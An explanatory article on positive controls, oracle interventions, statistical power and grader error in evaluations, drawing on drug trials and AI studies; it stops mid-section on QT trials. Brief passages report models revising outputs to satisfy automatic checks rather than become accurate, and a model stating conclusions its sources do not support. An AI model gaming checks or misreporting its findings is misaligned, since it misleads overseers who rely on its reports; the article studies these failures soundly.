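# Positive controls and oracle interventions: checking that an evaluation can detect the effect it claims to measure

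## What a positive control tells you about an evaluation

A positive control is a condition with a known effect, which experimenters include to check that a test can detect that effect. If the test misses it, then finding no effect for another condition is little evidence that there is none. Laboratory scientists and doctors who run drug trials routinely use positive controls, and physicists, web companies and people who evaluate AI systems have their own versions.

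Positive controls are needed to interpret null results. Suppose a team compares a new method with a baseline and finds a difference of zero. The method may do nothing, or it may work but the score cannot register the improvement, perhaps because the questions are so easy that both arms get full marks, or because a script fed the same file to both. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (Zhang and Yao, 2026), a study of how listeners respond to sound, observes that a failed measurement and an absent effect "produce the same number". *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurements of the insides of language models that went wrong, each of which returned a plausible value rather than an error message.

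A third arm with a known effect helps distinguish an ineffective method from an evaluation that can't detect the effect. If the score moves for the known condition but stays flat for the new method, the team has learned something about the method. If it stays flat for both, the team has learned only that its evaluation has a problem.

### The terms, in a test tube and in a computer

Suppose a biochemist wants to know whether a plant extract contains a certain enzyme. She mixes the extract with a colourless chemical that the enzyme turns yellow, and the mixture stays clear. Before concluding that the extract has no enzyme, she checks two more tubes. The positive control contains a known amount of the purified enzyme, so it should turn yellow. The other tube holds the same liquid without the enzyme and should stay clear. It is a negative control, a condition known to have no effect, and it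 guards against seeing yellow where there is no enzyme. If both controls give the expected results, the clear extract is evidence that the enzyme is absent. If the purified enzyme also stays clear, the chemical may have degraded or the enzyme stock may be inactive, and she has to start again.

Before mixing anything, she should also write down the declared direction, which is whether she expects the reading to rise or fall. Some enzymes use up a substance that absorbs light, so in those assays more enzyme means a lower reading. If she doesn't record the direction in advance, she could mistake a large shift the wrong way for success.

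A manipulation check is a direct check that an intervention changed what it was supposed to change, made before anyone looks at the outcome score. Here she could measure the protein separately to confirm that the enzyme went into the tube. Assay sensitivity is a study's ability to tell an effective intervention from an ineffective one. The term comes from drug trials, where the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines it in much the same words.

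In computing, the experimenter often has the right answer on file and can supply it. This is called an oracle intervention, and it is a stronger kind of positive control because it does as well as any method could. *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a test where a language model writes out the three-dimensional shape of a protein. The paper compares tokenizers, which turn the shape into a string of codewords, one for each amino acid. The model writes such a string, a decoder turns it back into coordinates, and the TM-score measures how closely the result matches the real structure (1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 is the usual mark for the right overall fold). The model scored 0.662 with the best of eight tokenizers, while encoding the true structure and decoding it again gave 0.952. The difference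 of about 0.29, called the oracle gap, is an upper limit on what any better model could gain while writing in that code.

A second oracle covered a single step, selection. The model generated 32 versions of each protein, and the oracle picked the best by comparing all of them with the true structure, which raised the score by 0.0515. Better selection could therefore improve the score somewhat. A realistic selection rule, which did not use the true structure, raised the score by 0.0095, about a fifth of the oracle's gain.

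Their negative control was a string of random codewords. They now always run it because, in an earlier round, they reported a TM-score of 0.168 as a capability of their model, and only afterwards found that random codewords scored 0.185 through the same decoder.

### Who gains from an insensitive test

An insensitive test does not do equal harm in all directions. Much depends on what the people running it hope to find.

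Drug regulators use the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. In a superiority trial, the sponsor hopes to show that a new drug beats the control. If the trial lacks assay sensitivity, a useful drug may go no further, but an ineffective drug is not made to look effective. In a non-inferiority trial, the sponsor hopes to show that the new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a margin fixed beforehand. Here a lack of assay sensitivity favors the sponsor, because two drugs look alike when both work and also, as FDA notes, when neither worked in that trial. *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a consultation draft from the European Medicines Agency, states that a lack of assay sensitivity raises the chance of a false finding of non-inferiority but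 not of a false finding of superiority.

Schumi and Wittes (2011) write in *Through the looking glass* that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless", and they give an extreme case. A fault in the randomisation mixes the two arms, so that half the patients in each group get the new drug and half get the old one. With invented numbers, if the old drug cures 70% of patients and the new one 40%, both mixed groups have a cure rate near 55%. A superiority test would show no difference, so nobody would wrongly claim that the new drug is better. But a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 percentage points and enough patients would pass the new drug as no worse, even though its cure rate is 30 points lower.

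Safety tests have the same problem. The people who run them usually hope to report no effect, and a less sensitive test makes that easier. According to FDA, even when a placebo-controlled trial looks for a lack of difference on a safety measure, the critical question is whether it could have detected a difference if there were one. A successful superiority trial has shown that it could, because it detected one, but a successful non-inferiority trial provides no such evidence unless someone designs it to.

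Researchers have often reported that there is no difference without asking whether their study could have detected one. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* cites a systematic review of 88 papers from 1992 to 1996 that claimed two treatments were equivalent. In 67% of them, the claim was based on a test for superiority that found no significant difference. The figures are old and cover only medicine, but people who compare software can just as easily mistake "we found no significant difference" for "there is no difference."

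A study meant to show that a change does no harm often uses a deliberately worse condition as its positive control. *Dose reduction and withdrawal strategy for TNF-inhibitors* describes the design of a trial in which patients with inflammatory joint disease cut back on their medication. It discusses adding an arm that would clearly do worse, because its patients would not get the drug back when their disease flared up. Finding that arm inferior would show that the trial could detect inferiority. The investigators decided against it, partly because earlier placebo comparisons had shown that their outcome measures respond to treatment. That evidence is a reasonable but weaker substitute, since it shows that the measures have worked before, not that they worked in this trial. Software evaluators seldom face this dilemma, because they can usually damage an output on purpose without hurting anyone.

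### What the score can do, and why

Once the control is in place, the score can move as predicted, stay the same, or move in the opposite direction, and each of these results has more than one possible cause.

| Score under the positive control | Possible causes | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the declared direction, by more than noise | Score and control both work, or both are reversed | Verify the control's effect without using the score |
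| Does not move | The score is insensitive, the control never delivered its effect, or there are too few observations | Run a manipulation check, then try a stronger control |
| Moves the other way | The score is reversed, or the control is | Score two outputs whose order nobody disputes |

In the bottom row, a reversed measurement is a score that moves in the opposite direction from the quantity it measures. A miswired control is a positive control that was built incorrectly and so doesn't deliver its intended effect. The error may cancel the effect or reverse it.

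Passing a positive control shows that an evaluation can detect effects of the same kind and of at least roughly the same size. An oracle intervention usually produces the largest effect available, so passing with one is only weak evidence that the evaluation could detect a small improvement. In one of Zhang and Yao's analyses, of individual listeners, the controls passed and the result was null. They then calculated that, with about 30 rated trials per person, the analysis would have detected even a correlation of 0.40 only 13% of the time. *What Would Falsify It? (2026)*, on evidence about how language models explain themselves, similarly limits a null result to the intervention tested, at the site and strength used and on the endpoint measured, and treats it as support for no more than "not established".

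A control can also score below the baseline without anything being reversed. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the internal pattern behind a model's refusals overlaps with its patterns for moral content. The positive control was a set of moral patterns, held out one at a time, which ought to overlap with the remaining ones more than random patterns do. At the point in the text where the model settles on refusing, the held-out patterns scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random patterns' 95th percentile of 0.557. The model's activity at that point varies along only about 15 effective dimensions, so almost any two patterns overlap. A low score for refusal there would have looked like evidence that refusal and morality are separate, even though the test could not distinguish related patterns from random ones.

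A positive control sometimes has the opposite of its intended effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient (2026)* includes a positive control that removes the direction most closely tied to a given word from a language model's internal activity. This should damage the prediction of that word more than the prediction of other text. It always did in the two layers tested in a model with 160 million parameters, but in one layer of a larger model it did the opposite for 93% of the words. The test under examination detected the control in only 7% of cases in that layer, and anyone who saw only that figure would have blamed the test. The paper uses the control only where its effect is reversed less than 10% of the time.

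### Two reversals that cancel

The worst case is easy to miss in the top row of the table. Let *s* be +1 if the score rises with the quantity of interest and −1 if the score is reversed. Let *c* be +1 if the control pushes that quantity in the intended direction and −1 if it pushes the other way. The observed shift in the control's score then has the sign *s × c*. A new method does not use the control's implementation, so if it helps, its shift has the sign *s*.

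| Score, *s* | Control, *c* | Shift under the control, *s × c* | Shift for a new method that truly helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + (passes) | + |
| + | − | − (fails) | + |
| − | + | − (fails) | − |
| − | − | + (passes) | − |

The control passes in both the first and last rows, but the verdicts on the new method are opposite. Strictly, then, a pass shows that *s* and *c* are equal, but not that either is positive.

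Suppose a team scores written answers with a script that reports the number of errors per page under the name "quality". Ordinary answers have 10 errors. The team means to use corrected answers with 2 errors as the positive control, but someone loads deliberately damaged answers with 18 by mistake. "Quality" rises from 10 to 18, as the team had declared it should, so the team accepts the result. When a new method later reduces the errors to 6, "quality" falls from 10 to 6 and the team rejects the method.

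A positive control can pass even when the score is reversed, if the control is reversed too. Two such mistakes would rarely occur independently, but they can share a cause. The same person may have written the scoring script and the control with the same wrong idea of which way the scale runs. A team may also add the second mistake while debugging, if the control fails because the score is reversed and they "fix" it by flipping the control. Running the control again on more data will not reveal the problem, because the two reversals cancel every time.

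The team can expose this with any check that determines one sign independently of the other. They can count the errors in the control arm's files by hand, which gives *c*, or score a good answer and a plainly bad one without using the control's code, which gives *s*. Either check is enough, because the team can then work out the other sign from the observed shift. A second positive control also helps if somebody builds it in a different way, but one that shares the first control's code is likely to share its sign error.

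The check that a control is valid also has to be independent of the score used to detect it, which is easy to get wrong. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used the same score to determine both whether the control was valid and whether the test had detected it. The paper acknowledges this and notes that its detection rates of 79% and 100% in the two accepted layers depend on that choice.

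### An intervention that never arrived

The method under test, like a control, can fail to be delivered, so it is worth running a manipulation check on it as well. In the study by Liu and colleagues, such a check overturned an apparently clear result.

Their best tokenizer, DPLM-2, represents each codeword as a string of 13 bits. When the trained model wrote a wrong codeword, it differed from the correct one by 3.29 bits on average, about half (0.506) the average for random wrong codewords. Small errors like these do little damage to the structure. When they flipped one bit at 30% of the positions in a true structure, the TM-score dropped by 0.019, compared with 0.347 when they put random codewords at the same share of positions. They suspected that this was why the model did so well with DPLM-2. If so, training the model on the bits themselves should improve it further.

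The first attempt kept the ordinary training target but gave partial credit to codewords only a few bits away from the right one. It had no detectable effect. After the full training run, the TM-score on the main evaluation set had changed by −0.0001 (interval −0.0078 to +0.0075), and the treated model did better than the baseline on 50.8% of the proteins.

The researchers had committed in advance to discard any null result unless the intervention had demonstrably changed the pattern of the model's errors. In this run the ratio was 0.507, against 0.506 at baseline, and the share of wrong codewords was 92.3%, against 92.4%, so they declared the run void. The amount of partial credit, which they had copied from a common convention, was too small to have an effect. They write that without the check, they would have published the result as evidence that training on the bits does not help.

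The second attempt went further and trained the model to predict every bit separately. At the first checkpoint, the ratio had moved from 0.537 to 0.526, and the TM-score had changed by +0.002, +0.014 and −0.002 on the three evaluation sets. The paper treats this null result as informative and explains it by noting that the ratio stops improving before ordinary training ends, which leaves little for the intervention to add.

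This second verdict looks less secure than the first. The TM-score changed by +0.014, just above the 0.013 threshold below which the authors treat two scores as indistinguishable. More importantly, the claim that the intervention arrived depends on a shift of 0.011 in the ratio, and how much the ratio varies between identical runs is unclear. The authors repeated one training run to measure noise, but with a tokenizer whose codewords are not strings of bits, so the repeat measures noise in the TM-score but not in the ratio. Training the DPLM-2 baseline a second time would show whether 0.011 is more than chance.

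## How large a shift the evaluation must be able to detect

Whether a shift of 0.011 means anything depends on how much the measurement varies when nothing relevant has changed. The standard error of the difference between two conditions describes the typical size of that chance variation. It also determines the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. An evaluation can pass its positive control even if its minimum detectable effect is far larger than any improvement its users care about.

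### From the standard error to the minimum detectable effect

Take two conditions with *n₁* and *n₂* independent observations, whose standard deviations are *s₁* and *s₂*. The standard error of the difference between their averages is

SE = √(*s₁*²/*n₁* + *s₂*²/*n₂*).

For pass-or-fail results with a pass rate *p*, *s*² is *p*(1 − *p*).

In a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, a difference is significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference will fall short of that threshold by chance half the time, and the study will miss the effect. For the study to detect the effect 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, so the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

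Suppose a model answers about 60% of questions correctly, and a team asks 400 questions under each of two conditions. The standard error is √(2 × 0.24/400), or 3.5 percentage points, and the minimum detectable effect is 9.7 points. Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many questions. Asking the same 400 questions in both conditions is usually an easier way to reduce it, because the team can then analyze the difference on each question. If the two conditions disagree on only 10% of the questions, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points and the minimum detectable effect to 4.4.

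Some designs can't reach significance however strong the effect is. Zhang and Yao edited sound recordings at four strengths and at first correlated the four average responses with the strength of the edit. One of the correlations was 1.0. But four points can fall in 24 orders, two of which are perfect (one rising, one falling), so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. They then switched to a test on the 80 individual recordings. A rank test with three training runs per condition has the same problem, because its p-value can't go below 0.10, and so does a randomization test with too few draws.

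A team can do this arithmetic before running the full experiment. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a system that controls a simulated robot. They wanted to know whether combining two ways of saving computation affects the system's success by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. From a pilot with 16 starting situations, they estimated a minimum detectable effect of 0.0265 to 0.0583, which is 5 to 11 times the effect of one of the savings alone (0.0053). They did not run the full experiment, and they call the question open rather than reporting no effect.

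Their rule was to launch only if 1.96 standard errors would be smaller than the difference they needed to detect. This rule is lenient, because a design that only just meets it has about a 50% chance of detecting that difference. A team that wants an 80% chance would need to use 2.8 standard errors instead.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues report what they describe as the largest public randomized trial of whether language models help beginners with dual-use synthetic biology, which could serve harmful as well as useful ends. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience used either language models or only the internet for five laboratory tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The success rate was 5.2% with language models and 6.6% with only the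 internet.

Only one split of 153 people produces those two percentages, 4 of 77 with language models and 5 of 76 without. To be detectable, the success rate in the model arm would have had to be about 22%. At that rate, the difference between the arms is 2.8 times the standard error. Using the standard error at the observed rates, 3.8 percentage points, gives a required difference of 10.7 points and a success rate of only about 17%. This is too low because a rate of 17% varies more from sample to sample than a rate of 5%, so the standard error grows with the effect. A common variant, which pools the two arms to set the significance line, gives 22.5%, and an exact test, which suits such small counts better, would need a somewhat higher rate.

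The language models would have had to more than triple the success rate for the trial to detect the gain reliably. If they had doubled it to 13%, the trial would have found a significant difference only about 28% of the time. Detecting a doubling 80% of the time would take about 320 people in each arm.

The trial is still informative. The minimum detectable effect describes the design, but once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects remain plausible. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 8.8 points in favour of the internet to 6.1 points in favour of the language models. The trial is decent evidence that models from mid-2025 did not triple the success rate on this outcome, but weak evidence against a near doubling, which would also matter to anyone worried about misuse.

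The trial had two arms, and neither tested a kind of help already known to work. A third arm might have done so, for example by having an experienced technician coach participants. With success rates this close to zero, such an arm would have shown whether any help could raise them under the trial's conditions.

A null result is easier to interpret when the paper also reports the minimum detectable effect. *Causal Stability Selection* (2026) looks for characteristics that predict which patients benefit from adding an antibody to chemotherapy for colorectal cancer. The method selected five characteristics, which were then tested on 259 held-out patients. The interval excluded zero only for platelet count. The paper reports that the minimum detectable effect for the other four greatly exceeded the estimated effect, so readers know not to treat them as disproved.

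### What an imperfect grader does to the shift

The calculation so far assumes that every output is scored correctly. But graders (the programs, models or people that score outputs) make mistakes, which shrink the shift that the statistical test has to detect.

Let *τ* be the share of outputs with a real fault. The grader flags faulty outputs at rate *d* and sound outputs at rate *f*. The share it flags is then

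*τd* + (1 − *τ*)*f*.

Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, use this identity to work out how far a grader's errors displace a reported rate. It also shows what happens to a change. If a new method moves the true share of faults from *τ₀* to *τ₁* while *d* and *f* stay the same, subtracting one flagged share from the other leaves

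(*τ₁* − *τ₀*)(*d* − *f*).

The grader multiplies every true change by *d* − *f*. Since the required sample grows with the inverse square of the shift, the team needs roughly 1/(*d* − *f*)² times as many outputs as it would with a perfect grader. When *f* exceeds *d*, the factor is negative and the score moves in the opposite direction to the true change. The sign of *d* − *f* is the *s* used above for two reversals that cancel.

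The table shows what different graders would report for a method that cuts the true share of faulty outputs from 30% to 20%. The last column gives the number of outputs needed per condition to detect the change in the flagged share 80% of the time.

| *d* | *f* | *d* − *f* | Share flagged, before and after | Outputs needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 30% → 20% | 290 |
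| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 34% → 26% | 510 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 42% → 38% | 2,350 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 50% → 50% | no number is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 58% → 62% | 2,350, to detect a change in the wrong direction |

The numbers rise a little faster than 1/(*d* − *f*)² because the grader's errors also push the flagged shares toward 50%, where pass-or-fail results vary most.

A positive control made of faulty outputs measures only *d*. A grader that flags every output passes this control with *d* = 1, but its *f* is also 1, so its score is the same however many outputs are faulty. Measuring *f* requires a negative control made of sound outputs.

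Kurban and colleagues built six sets of automatic checks for claims that models make about materials, such as where a peak lies in an X-ray diffraction pattern. They planted violations in real reference data at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and the checks caught every one. In the process, they found that their magnetism check compared a computed value with exactly zero, so it misfired on 82 of 3,000 real materials whose values were only nearly zero. Human reviewers of real flagged cases then agreed with 77.2% of the flags for diffraction and at least 88.6% for each of the other five sets, in one case after the team had revised the check.

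That agreement figure is the grader's precision (the share of its flags that are right), not 1 − *f*. Calculating *f* from precision also requires the share of outputs that the grader flags. In the diffraction audit, the checks flagged about 49% of the claims from the two models whose outputs people reviewed. If 77.2% of the flags were right and the checks missed nothing, about 38% of the claims were wrong and *f* was about 0.18. The checks would then shrink a true change by about a fifth and raise the required sample by half. The assumption that the checks miss nothing is weak, because the planted violations support it only for the kinds of violation that were planted.

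Precision can also change a lot when the same grader is used on new material. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) examined a program that looks for economic announcements through sudden moves in stock-futures prices. On the Federal Reserve's meeting days, when every candidate was a real announcement, none of its detections was false. On business days 6 to 16 of each month, when about a tenth of the candidates were real, 81.7% of its detections were false. Someone who averaged its precision on the Federal Reserve dates and on a second list where most candidates were real would have expected 95.5% precision on business days 6 to 16, but it was 18.3%.

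The program had a scaling error. It compared each two-minute price move with the variation expected in one second, so it flagged about 36% of ordinary price movements. The error could not show on the Federal Reserve dates because none of them were ordinary days. The published counts for the business days imply a *d* of about 0.66, so *d* − *f* was about 0.30. An evaluation that used this program as its grader would need about 11 times as many observations as one with a perfect grader.

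All of this assumes that *d* and *f* are the same in both conditions. If 30% of outputs are faulty and a new method only makes the faults harder to spot, so that *d* drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the flagged share falls by 6 points even though the outputs are no better. Kurban and colleagues saw something similar when they showed models which of their claims the checks had flagged and let them revise. The share of claims that passed rose for all four models, including from 37% to 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But after revision, only 29.8% of the diffraction claims and 9.9% of those about another kind of spectrum were accurate by a stricter standard. The researchers conclude that the models had mostly moved to values the checks accept rather than to the right ones.

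### The most that any method could gain

An evaluation team seldom knows how large an effect to expect from a new method, but it can often find the oracle gap, which is the largest effect any method could have. If this gap is smaller than the minimum detectable effect, the evaluation cannot detect an improvement from any method, and the team can learn this before testing any.

Huang and colleagues discovered this in their own project. An earlier version tested a component meant to correct the timing of events used in forecasts. For the oracle intervention, they gave the same forecasting method the true timestamps. This improved the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a forecast's spread of probabilities lies from what happened, by 0.024. The score varied by about as much between training runs with different random seeds. They retracted the experiment before drawing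 conclusions from it, and they ask others not to cite its results. Their later paper recommends running this oracle check before comparing any methods.

If the standard deviation between seeds was also 0.024, the standard error of the difference between two single runs was √2 × 0.024, or 0.034. The minimum detectable effect was then 0.095, about four times the gain a perfect method could achieve. Detecting a perfect method would have taken about 16 runs per condition, and detecting one that achieved half of the possible gain would have taken about 63. A comparison is therefore possible in principle when the gap is the size of the seed noise, but few teams would pay for that many training runs.

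*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) trains a model against either a correct answer key or one written by a language model, and measures how often the trained model's answers are valid. The rate was 0.567 before training and averaged 0.911 after training on the correct key, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across six seeds. The oracle gap of 0.344 is more than a hundred times that standard deviation, which leaves plenty of room to detect smaller shifts. Training on the language model's key gave 0.726, a little under half of the gain from the correct key, and its best run (0.764) was well below the worst run with the correct key (0.904).

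The oracle gap is an estimate, and it can be too large when the oracle is scored on the same results it used to choose. In another part of the robot study, the system proposed eight candidate actions in each situation, and the researchers tried every candidate twice. An oracle that chose the action with the best results, and was scored on those same results, beat random choice by 7.1 percentage points, partly because some of the chosen actions had been lucky. When the choice was separated from the scoring, the estimated gain was 1.40 points.

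Even the 1.40-point difference might be due to chance. When Liu, Sun and colleagues treated every situation as an independent observation, the 95% interval ran from +0.31 to +2.60. But situations from the same robot episode resemble one another, and when the researchers treated whole episodes as the independent units, the interval widened to −0.25 to +3.40, which includes zero. In 82% of the 263 situations, every candidate had the same outcome, so no selector could have helped. The study's learned selector did 1.66 points worse than random choice, but with so few situations where the choice mattered, that may not mean it is a bad selector.

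### Setting the smallest shift that counts

Evaluators can use a large oracle gap to decide, before the run, how big a shift should count as success. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes software that stops an AI agent from reporting conclusions that its checks don't justify. On 480 tasks, with scores out of 100, the agent averaged 30.1 when the software only refused unjustified conclusions, 45.5 when it also pointed the agent to useful checks, and 59.2, the maximum possible on these tasks, when it ran the remaining checks itself. The gap between refusal alone and the maximum is 29.1 points.

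A team working on these tasks could require a gain of 5 points or a fifth of the gap, whichever is larger, which here is 5.8 points. The fraction scales the requirement to what is achievable, and the fixed floor keeps tiny gains from counting when the gap is small. If the floor is larger than the whole gap, no method can pass, and the team needs a different evaluation. The requirement should also be no smaller than the minimum detectable effect, or the study will often miss methods that meet it.

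Setting a minimum shift doesn't help if the score doesn't measure what matters. The same language model, answering directly without any tools, scored 30.3 on these tasks, almost the same as under refusal alone. Yet 42.1% of its direct answers reported a conclusion that the source records didn't support, whereas with *PRIME* it reported none. This score couldn't distinguish the two at any sample size, so Khosravi and Huo report unsupported conclusions separately.

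The size and direction of a shift need separate requirements. Dapaah, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) have published a plan, *Training Dynamics of Neural Software Defect Predictors under Coupled Data-Quality Issues*, for a study of programs that predict which parts of software contain bugs. They will damage the training data in controlled ways, for instance by making buggy examples rarer in five steps, from one for every sound example to one for every five. As a manipulation check, they will recompute a measure of imbalance after every step. The measure must change by at least 0.10 in total and in the expected direction, with a rank correlation of at least 0.70 between step and measure.

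Each condition would be weak alone. A measure that rose by only 0.001 at every step would have a perfect rank correlation, and five values in random order reach a rank correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time. The planned steps should pass easily, since the measure's formula gives 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.53 and 0.62 for the five ratios. The 0.10 is the authors' working threshold, and they plan to vary related thresholds to see whether their conclusions change.

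### The Z-prime factor and its blind spot

Drug companies screen hundreds of thousands of compounds by putting each in a small well and reading a signal, often only once. They need to know whether a single reading can tell an active compound from an inactive one. Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg (1999), in *A Simple Statistical Parameter for Use in Evaluation and Validation of High Throughput Screening Assays*, proposed the measure that the field still uses, which they calculate from positive and negative control wells:

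Z′ = 1 − 3(*σₚ* + *σₙ*) / |*μₚ* − *μₙ*|.

Here *μₚ* and *μₙ* are the average readings of the positive and negative controls, and *σₚ* and *σₙ* are their standard deviations. Z′ is the fraction of the distance between the averages that remains after excluding a band of three standard deviations around each one. If the positive controls average 100 and the negative controls 20, both with a standard deviation of 5, the bands cover 30 of the 80 units between the averages and Z′ is 0.625. With standard deviations of 10, it is 0.25. The bands touch when Z′ is zero and overlap when it is negative. By convention, an assay with a Z′ of at least 0.5 is considered excellent for screening.

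Z′ is stricter than the minimum detectable effect because it concerns single readings. Adding wells makes the averages more precise without making any single reading more reliable. If the forecasting experiment's two conditions both had a standard deviation of 0.024, a gap of 0.024 between their means would give a Z′ of −5.

Z′ uses the absolute value of the difference between the control means, so it doesn't show the direction of the difference. If someone swaps the labels on the control wells, so that the positive controls average 20 and the negative controls 100, Z′ is still 0.625, and the reversed assay is still graded excellent. Anyone who uses Z′ for another kind of evaluation should therefore also report the sign of *μₚ* − *μₙ* and compare it with the declared direction.

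### Why one strong control is not enough

A positive control with a large effect can show which way a score moves, but not whether the evaluation can detect a small effect. For example, a bathroom scale that can weigh a person won't detect a letter in their pocket.

To find the smallest shift an evaluation can reliably detect, researchers can run the positive control at several strengths, starting at zero, and record how often the evaluation detects it at each one. Zero strength is a negative control and gives the false alarm rate. The strength at which detection reaches 80% is the minimum detectable effect, measured on the actual evaluation instead of calculated from a formula.

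*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) did this for a method of studying image-recognition networks. Some of these networks change how much they use their different parts depending on the image, which researchers call routing. Researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict from these internal signals whether the network's answer is right. If adding the routing signals improves a probe that already has the network's outputs, researchers tend to conclude that routing carries extra information about errors.

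They began at zero strength, replacing the real record of right and wrong answers with one generated from the network's confidence alone, so that routing could not add anything. The usual comparison still reported a gain in 308 of 600 evaluations. This happened because the software used accuracy to select which stage of the probe's training to keep, while the comparison scored the quality of the probe's probabilities, using measures such as log loss. Selecting by log loss removed the false alarms.

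They then implanted signals of known strength, measured in nats (learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.69 nats of information). The table shows the share of evaluations in which one version of the comparison showed a gain.

| How the software chose the probe | No signal | About 0.005 nats | About 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| By accuracy | 83 of 120 (69%) | 47 of 60 (78%) | 46 of 60 (77%) |
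| By log loss | 0 of 120 (0%) | 1 of 60 (2%) | 5 of 60 (8%) |

When the choice is made by accuracy, the comparison shows a gain most of the time whether or not there is one, and doubling the signal makes no difference. The last column alone would wrongly suggest that choosing by accuracy makes the comparison far more sensitive. Choosing by log loss gives few false alarms but also detects few real gains.

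In each of two further settings, the repaired comparison detected the 0.005-nat signal in none of 20 attempts and the 0.01-nat signal in at most one of 20. A different test compares the real routing signals with reshuffled ones that keep their estimated relation to the outputs. It detected the 0.005-nat signal in 11 of 20 attempts in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other, with one false alarm across the two settings, so a signal of this size was detectable. These detection rates are rough, since zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

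In all 22 groups of networks that Liang and colleagues examined, a positive control built from the network's outputs passed, but no group met their full set of requirements for routing. There is little reason to trust this null result, because the comparison mostly misses an implanted signal of 0.01 and real differences may be smaller. Where the reshuffling test did find evidence on real data, the average differences were only 0.0012 to 0.0054 nats, though Liang and colleagues caution that these are not on quite the same scale as the implanted signals. Without the implanted signals, a reader could easily mistake the null result for good evidence that routing adds nothing.

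Zhang and Yao's analysis of individual listeners, mentioned earlier for its low power, also had a strong control that passed. They were looking for a link between a person's brain recordings and that person's music ratings. As a control, they used the recordings to predict how far into the session each trial came, which should be possible because the electrodes and the listener's alertness drift over time. This worked for 29 of 31 listeners, with an average correlation of 0.573. Removing the traces of eye movements had raised the number from 26 to 29, but it did not reveal a link between the recordings and the ratings. They take this as evidence that noise was not the obstacle, but not as evidence that 30 rated trials per person were enough.

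To find out how many trials would be enough, they added artificial links of known strength to simulated data and ran the full analysis on them. Reaching 80% detection took 314 trials per person for a correlation of 0.40, 564 for 0.30, and nearly 4,900 for 0.10. The textbook formula for a single correlation of 0.40 gives only about 47. The difference is probably because their analysis must also identify which of many features of the recording carry the link, which the formula doesn't account for. This is a good reason to run a known effect through the whole evaluation rather than rely on 2.8 standard errors.

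They also varied the number of observations instead of the strength of the effect, using a response that is certainly present, the brain's reaction to a tone. With 240 tones per person, scalp electrodes detected the reaction in 72 of 75 people (96%). With 30 tones, the electrodes detected it in 53%, and heart rate measurements in only 23%. Cutting the number of observations is often the easiest way to weaken a control, because it requires no new materials.

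Where an oracle intervention exists, a team can make weaker versions by giving the right answer on only some of the items. Correcting a random share *q* of the outputs shifts the average score by *q* times the oracle gap. In the protein test described earlier, the gap was about 0.29 and the researchers treated differences below 0.013 as indistinguishable, so correcting about 4.5% of the structures would produce a shift of roughly the smallest size they could detect. However, this kind of control makes a few outputs perfect, whereas a real method may make many outputs slightly better, and a pass-or-fail grader could detect the first change but miss the second.

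When running controls at several strengths would cost too much, the next best choice is a single control whose effect is about as small as the smallest effect that matters. In heart-safety trials of new drugs, that is around 5 milliseconds.

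## Heart-safety trials of new drugs and the moxifloxacin control

Some drugs, including drugs for conditions unrelated to the heart, slow the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. On an electrocardiogram (ECG), this delay appears as a longer QT interval, the time from the start of the main pumping chambers' electrical activation to the end of their recovery. The interval is roughly 400 milliseconds (ms) in a healthy adult. A longer interval raises the risk of torsade de pointes, an abnormal heart rhythm that can lead to sudden death. Several drugs have been taken off the market because they caused this rhythm.

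Torsade is too rare to measure directly in most trials. Darpo (2018), in *Clinical ECG Assessment*, notes that researchers very rarely confirm a dangerous rhythm even in development programs with up to 20,000 patients, except with a few potent drugs. They therefore measure the QT interval, usually in healthy volunteers. FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) states that drugs that lengthen the average interval by about 5 ms or less do not appear to cause torsade, so researchers look for larger effects.

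Five milliseconds is little more than 1% of the interval, and posture, meals and the time of day all move it too. A faster heartbeat also shortens it, which researchers correct for by calculating

QTc = QT / RR^γ,

where RR is the time between beats in seconds and γ is ⅓ in the most common version, Fridericia's. A QT interval of 360 ms at 75 beats per minute (RR = 0.8) becomes a QTc of 388 ms. With so many ways to lose a small effect, a trial that finds no lengthening is reassuring only if it could have found some.

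### The four arms

*Evaluation of the Effect of Momelotinib on Cardiac Repolarization* describes a typical "thorough QT study". Each of the 48 healthy volunteers took four treatments in random order: 200 mg of momelotinib, 800 mg of momelotinib, a placebo, and 400 mg of the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which is known to lengthen the QT interval.

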